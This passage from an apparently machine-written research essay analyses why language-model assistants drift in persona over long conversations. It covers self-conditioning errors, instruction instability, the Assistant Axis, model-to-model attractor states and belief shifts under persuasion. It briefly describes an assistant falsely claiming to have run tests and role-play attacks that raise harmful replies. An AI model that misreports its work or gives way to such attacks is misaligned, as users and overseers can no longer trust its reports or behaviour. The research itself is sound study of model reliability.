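When a model continues from a wrong number, the error resembles the self-delusion in the earlier two-box example, where a model took its own guess as evidence about the prize. Ortega and colleagues also imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then says cheeseburgers again when asked.

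The mathematical difference is a single factor. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the model's action and $o$ what happens next. If an informed expert chose the action, the correct posterior is

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

If the model chose it without knowing $\theta$, the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ has to go:

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

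The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the action as an intervention. The model can still learn from its consequences.

#### A two-step case

Suppose a user's program has a fault in either line 12 or line 30, and the two are equally likely given the context. In the training text, experts who have examined a program name the right line 90% of the time. The assistant guesses line 12. The user rewrites that line and reports that the program still fails. Rewriting a line fails to fix the program 20% of the time if the fault was in that line, and always if it was in the other one.

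| Stage | Probability of line 12 if the guess counts as evidence | Probability of line 12 if the guess is an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the guess | 50% | 50% |
| After the guess | 90% | 50% |
| After the failed rewrite | 64% | 17% |

A model that counts its own guess as evidence still favours line 12 after the failed rewrite, when it should strongly favour line 30. If it had named line 12 twice before the user's report and given each statement full weight as evidence, it would still assign line 12 a probability of 94%.

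The model should still count the same reply as evidence about the persona, because the reply helps determine the persona. Ortega and colleagues give the general rule that conditioning on an action is correct if the action comes before the hidden variable in the causal order and helps determine it.

What an assistant writes can't change what it has already done, just as it can't change the program's fault. If an assistant writes that it has run the tests when it hasn't, a network trained on human text may still predict the confident follow-up of someone who really ran them. A model can therefore correctly infer a conscientious persona from its earlier replies but wrongly infer that the work was done.

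Both formulas give the same answer when the context already establishes the fact. If the user has pasted an error message that names line 30, for example, an accurate model can use that instead of its own guess.

A network with no inference gap would still make the mistake in the table. Human experts usually look at a program before naming the faulty line, so exact inference under the training distribution treats a confident claim as evidence that the writer has looked at the program. Closing the gap $G(c)$ on human text would bring the network closer to this error, because the assistant's guess comes from a process that the training text doesn't contain.

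### Training on the model's own output

One might hope to remove all these problems by training on conversations that the model has written. In its simplest form, this does nothing. If a network with predictions $q$ writes replies $y$ in a context $c$, and training then uses those replies as targets for new predictions $q'$, the expected loss is

$$H\big(q(\cdot\mid c)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q'(\cdot\mid c)\big),$$

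which is lowest when $q'=q$. The network is already the best predictor of its own samples. To improve it, training needs information from elsewhere, such as corrected replies, rewards or a choice of which conversations to keep.

Selecting which conversations to train on can improve behaviour without improving inference. If a developer keeps only the runs in which persona A wrote the replies, training on them raises the prior for A, and persona B writes the replies in fewer later runs. But this doesn't train the network to weigh evidence for B, so it might be slow to recognise B if that persona did appear.

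*Scheduled sampling* mixes the model's predictions into human text during training, which brings in outside information. *SOAR* (2026) describes it as a partial remedy. But the human continuation may not fit the altered text. If the model changes "Paris" to "Lyon" in a sentence about a city on the Seine, training still rewards it for predicting "Seine".

Direct tests of training on a model's own output have had mixed results:

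- He and colleagues tested a model trained to write text that a second network couldn't tell from human text. It made smaller errors on its own text than on real text, so this training did remove exposure bias. But its writing was still worse overall than that of an ordinary language model.
- *S²LMR* (2026) trained a system to find relevant passages in several steps, using either correct earlier steps or the system's own predictions. The two versions performed similarly at the training length, but the one trained on its own predictions got worse faster as the context grew.

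Another method reduced the problem in *diffusion language models*, which start with a fully masked reply and fill it in gradually. *MemDLM* (2026) compared the models' loss on partial replies they filled in themselves with their loss on correct partial replies. The ratio rose steeply in a standard model and much less in one trained with a modified method. Qwen3's reasoning mode is also encouraging, but Sinha and colleagues couldn't tell whether reinforcement learning or the reduced influence of past turns was responsible.

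Training on real conversations could help more with self-delusion. In logs of the assistant's own chats, its guesses about line 12 were right only half the time. A network trained to predict the users' next messages in those logs would learn this rate instead of the 90% it learned from experts. If the developer computes the loss only on the assistant's replies, however, the network learns this less directly. Ortega and colleagues propose teaching a network to treat its actions as interventions by training it with *counterfactual* signals, which show what an informed expert would have done in the same situation.

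Artificial dialogues between a user and persona A or B would allow a cleaner test of persona inference. One copy of a network would train on dialogues from the original source. A second would write its own replies and train on the exact next-reply probabilities for each context it created. A third would train on exact probabilities for contexts from the source, to show how much of any improvement came from the better targets alone. If the second copy had the smallest inference gap after 300 self-written replies, training on its own text would have helped.

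## Changes of persona observed in long conversations

Several research groups have followed assistants through long conversations and seen their behaviour change. Such a change has at least four possible explanations:

- Correct updating: the conversation contains evidence for a different kind of speaker, so an exact reasoner would change its predictions too.
- Weak use of early text: the network relies too little on instructions or replies near the start.
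- Post-training on short exchanges: developers have reinforced the Assistant persona mainly in the first few turns of a conversation.
- A poorly trained posterior: the network misjudges the evidence about the speaker because it had little practice on such inputs.

Of these explanations, only correct updating involves no inference gap. The others overlap. Post-training on short exchanges could leave a network with a poor posterior, and weak use of early text could be a symptom of this. None of the studies below compared a model with an exact posterior, so they can make some explanations less likely but can't measure the gap.

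### Instructions that lose their hold

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. One might have to reply in French, for example, and the other to be very happy. To test a copy at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a fixed question, and a program scored the answer from 0 to 1.

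In 200 conversations with random pairs of instructions, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5, which like LLaMA2 is now an old model, followed its instructions better, but its score still fell by 10%.

The persona-convergence argument predicts the opposite, because each obedient reply should make the next reply more likely to obey. However, some of the instructions leave little trace in ordinary replies. One category gave the chatbot facts to remember, which it had no reason to mention in casual talk, so its replies added no evidence that it was following the instruction. Drift on an instruction that shows in every reply, such as one to reply in French, would count more heavily against the argument.

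Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to the system prompt fades. They plotted the share of attention on the prompt for one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. It stayed level while the model wrote a reply and dropped between rounds. They then developed *split-softmax*, which increases the prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k=0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Both split-softmax and repeating the system prompt made the model follow its instructions better but lowered its accuracy on a general knowledge test.

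A successful remedy doesn't establish the cause of the drift, because strengthening the prompt's influence would counteract drift from any cause, including correct updating on the partner's text. A fading instruction also can't fully explain the result, because on its own it would return the chatbot to its default style, but this chatbot adopted its partner's. Li and colleagues think the underlying cause is training on text continuation or single exchanges, but testing that would require comparing models trained on dialogues of different lengths.

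### Topic and length

Lu and colleagues tracked the persona inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its hidden states for each role. The *Assistant Axis* is the average hidden state of the default Assistant minus the average over the roles. Projecting a reply's hidden state onto this axis measures how close the model is to its usual persona.

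Other language models then played the user in 100 conversations on each of four topics, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with each of the three language models that played the user.

Length alone can't explain the drift, because conversations with similar numbers of turns ended at such different points on the axis. Fading attention to a system prompt can't explain it either, because the models tested had none. The drift could still be correct updating on the content of the conversation. In human text, a friend or counsellor usually replies when someone confides their grief, and a good predictor would take that into account. The models may also have had less post-training on therapy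 than on code, which would be a shortage of examples on the topic rather than of long examples.

The latest user message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. The 10% figure only weakly supports this conclusion, because a user who writes similar messages throughout would keep the position about the same, leaving little movement to predict even if earlier messages also mattered. A better test would compare replies to the same final message after different histories.

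#### The same question after different histories

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, did this with 57 real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent, mostly on software. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question, and discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. One question was "What's your favorite programming language and why?" In a fresh chat, a model might answer that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might choose Python.

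A language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it resembled the standard Assistant. The researchers compared these scores with those for answers given after meaningless filler text of the same length. In the main comparison, 23 models read the same session, which had 1,242 user turns. For 17 of them, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The table gives five examples, with differences calculated before rounding.

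| Model | Score after filler | Score after the session | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

A drop near zero doesn't always mean a model kept its usual persona. Llama 3.3 70B gave typical Assistant answers in both conditions, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 gave them in neither.

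Newer models vary just as much. Over ten sessions, the average drop was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. The measured drop also depends on which model does the scoring. For Claude Sonnet 5 over the full set of sessions, the average drop was 0.17 with the main judge, but ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges. The judges agreed more closely on which models drifted more.

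#### Early onset

The drift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints in the session and became slightly smaller later. But the standard inputs contained only about 30,000 characters (roughly ten average WildChat rounds), so later checkpoints didn't have longer inputs. When Ding and colleagues used the full text, the drop changed by 0.01 from start to end, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.18.

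Other measurements also show an early onset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped by 0.68 after a single agent step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had dropped by the same amount by step 25. A long conversation or a distant instruction cannot cause a change that appears after one step.

But the comparison with filler may hide an effect of length. In a separate analysis, the drop was 0.20 relative to filler and 0.68 relative to a fresh chat, so the filler seems to have caused most of the difference from a fresh chat. The models could have been responding to its length or to the nonsense. Thousands of words of nonsense are rare in training text, so a network's inference might be poor on them too.

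#### Style of the session and reminders

Shuffled text from the same session, or text from an unrelated one, had about as much effect as the real history. The models were therefore reacting to something that coding sessions have in common, such as their informal style. An exact reasoner might do the same if people who write that way tend to have favourite programming languages. Claude wrote the agent's side of the main session, so most of the 23 models were reading context written by a different model. How each would respond to its own long sessions remains untested.

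These models could evidently use an instruction from the start of a long input, so weak use of early instructions doesn't explain the results well. A reminder in the system prompt that the model is an AI without aesthetic preferences raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score after the session from 0.83 to 2.57. The other three Claude models in this test scored between 2.50 and 2.85. A reminder just before the question, combined with a short formatting example, did only a little better. But the system prompt reminder almost contains the answer to a question about favourites, so this may be weak evidence about other traits.

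Ding and colleagues also tested whether the Assistant Axis accounts for the change. They pushed Qwen 3 32B's hidden state back toward the Assistant end, but its answers didn't become more like the Assistant's. Lu and colleagues had more success with a different problem, harmful replies to role-play attacks. They cut these by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of general ability, by preventing the hidden state from moving too far from the Assistant end. The axis evidently affects some behaviour, but it isn't a complete measure of the persona.

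### Conversations between models

Two models talking only to each other often settle into a recognizable pattern. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanging symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state.

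Ko and Geiping had models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. They converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and style. When models talked to copies of themselves, these numbers started out similar across models, then gradually diverged as each model's replies moved toward their own region of the 384-dimensional space. The same happened when the copies had no side to defend, and repeated runs of selected debates ended with similar numbers.

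Ko and Geiping support the claim of separate regions with a score that divides the average squared distance to another model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They interpret values above one as separation, and all their models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the squared distance between points in two clouds already includes the spread of both clouds:

$$\text{score}=\frac{W_A+W_B+\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2}{W_A}.$$

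Here $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the spreads, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centres. The score is therefore above 1 even if the centres coincide, and it is exactly 2 for two identical clouds.

The models' habits are better evidence that they end up with different personas. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku averaged 0.331 for comments about the conversation itself, while the next highest model averaged 0.116. Nemotron scored 0.837 for agreement, compared with 0.123 for Grok 4.1.

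When different models talked to each other, they usually moved toward each other's regions. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way to its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku moved 27%. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, a model can take on habits that appear only in its partner's text.

#### Would an exact reasoner settle too?

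An exact reasoner that generates text by plain sampling also settles on one persona in each run, provided the personas remain distinguishable, so settling into a pattern isn't in itself a sign of poor inference. For such a reasoner, though, the share of runs that reach a given ending has to match that ending's probability at the start. If 90% of runs end in spiritual bliss, 90% of training conversations with the same opening should end that way. Such a high rate seems unlikely for ordinary text, although post-training may have changed the probabilities.

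Conversations between copies also violate the condition for this result. If, as in Li and colleagues' set-up, each copy receives the other's replies as user messages, its "user" writes like an assistant. In the earlier example, users complain less to the patient persona A than to the curt persona B, so a partner that never complains would raise the probability of A from 90% to 99.9% in ten messages. The reasoner would update correctly each time, but it would become far more certain than a conversation with another assistant justifies.

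One could test this by having a single open model write both sides of the conversation, sampling the user's messages from its own predictions of what a user would write. The unusual partner would be the likely cause if the strange endings became rare, but if they remained common, the network's predictions or its post-training would be more likely.

### Changed opinions

A persona can stay the same while its opinions change. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them talk with another model, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7% of cases. The rate was 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information. Claude Sonnet 4's stated beliefs shifted less often, in 24.9% and 27.2% of cases respectively.

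These figures are compatible with correct updating, because an open-minded speaker might also change their mind after hearing a good argument. They could also reflect a tendency to agree with the other side, which post-training can encourage. Some of the changes may be random. Even with no conversation in between, a model that gives the same answer 90% of the time would give different answers on two independent occasions 18% of the time, and an evenly divided model would do so 50% of the time.

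Geng and colleagues found smaller shifts when no one was trying to persuade the model. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers to political questions after reading long texts on related subjects, and 1.7% after researching the topics on the web. This suggests that a lot of text isn't enough to cause a large shift. But answers to the political questions may have been harder to shift than answers to the moral ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion.

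Over two to ten rounds of persuasion, models' stated beliefs changed early and then mostly levelled off, similar to the earlier persona experiments, where later evidence had less effect. Their behaviour, which Geng and colleagues measured by the tools they chose in a task, kept shifting as the conversation went on. Longer conversations also contained more arguments, so these results don't isolate the effect of length.

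In Ko and Geiping's debates, GPT and Gemini models tended to move toward neutral positions, while Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout.

Changes in one trait needn't extend to others. In Ding and colleagues' sessions, models continued to give standard answers to questions about their identity, such as "Are you a person?", even when they began to express preferences. The persona-convergence argument is mainly about traits such as honesty and willingness to cause harm, and a new favourite programming language is little evidence of a change in those. In a more relevant experiment, Lu and colleagues had models play a role in the first turn and then asked a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since models playing a demon gave more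 harmful answers than models playing an angel, though both roles were about equally far from the Assistant.

### How to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment needs conversations for which researchers can calculate the exact posterior. They could fine-tune two copies of a small language model to write as personas A and B, then fix their weights. A third model, which sees only the text, writes the user's messages. Its probabilities don't depend on which persona is replying, so its messages give no evidence about the persona. The exact log-odds after any dialogue are then the same running total as before, taken over the tokens of the replies and calculated from the two fixed copies' probabilities. The researchers train the network under test on a mixture of these dialogues and compare its predictions with the exact ones. He et al. used a known source in the same way for short texts,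 but these dialogues could run to hundreds of turns.

The researchers could then change one feature of a conversation at a time without changing the exact posterior:

| Change to the conversation | Likely cause if the network's belief changes |
|---|---|
| Add exchanges that A and B would write with equal probability | Length or distance |
| Move the informative replies from the start to the end, keeping their total evidence the same | Weak use of early text |
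| Replace the network's own replies with another writer's that carry the same evidence | Sensitivity to its own style |
| Have the user complain in every message, with the same total evidence in the replies | Misreading the user's messages |

The researchers should recalculate the exact log-odds for each edited conversation, because a reply may be less informative in one place than in another. They could estimate the network's belief from the probabilities it assigns to replies typical of A and B. That would avoid the disagreement between judges in Ding and colleagues' study.

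Replacing the model's own replies is especially important because most studies of drift don't separate the effect of a model's own text from that of other text. Li and colleagues' theory of attention predicts that the user's text weakens the system prompt's influence and that the model's own text hardly does. The earlier finding that models make more mistakes after reading their own mistakes suggests that a model's own text can matter too. Researchers could test both ideas on the same model by using matched replies.

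To test the effect of training on short exchanges, one could again compare copies of the network trained with and without long dialogues. If the copy trained with long dialogues came closer to the exact answer at turn 300, the other copy's amortization gap would be at least as large as that improvement, because both copies have the same architecture.

The experiment should also include conversations in which the network's inference about the persona ought to change. If persona B is writing, a network that still assigned high probability to persona A would look stable but be wrong. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for a different problem. It uses "persona drift" for errors in a model's record of the user's preferences, and argues that the model should revise that record when a preference really changes but not after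 a passing remark. For the Assistant's persona, too, the right measure is the distance from the exact posterior, not how little the model changes.

Similar edits would show which features of a conversation a released assistant responds to, but not whether it responds correctly, because its exact posterior is unknown.
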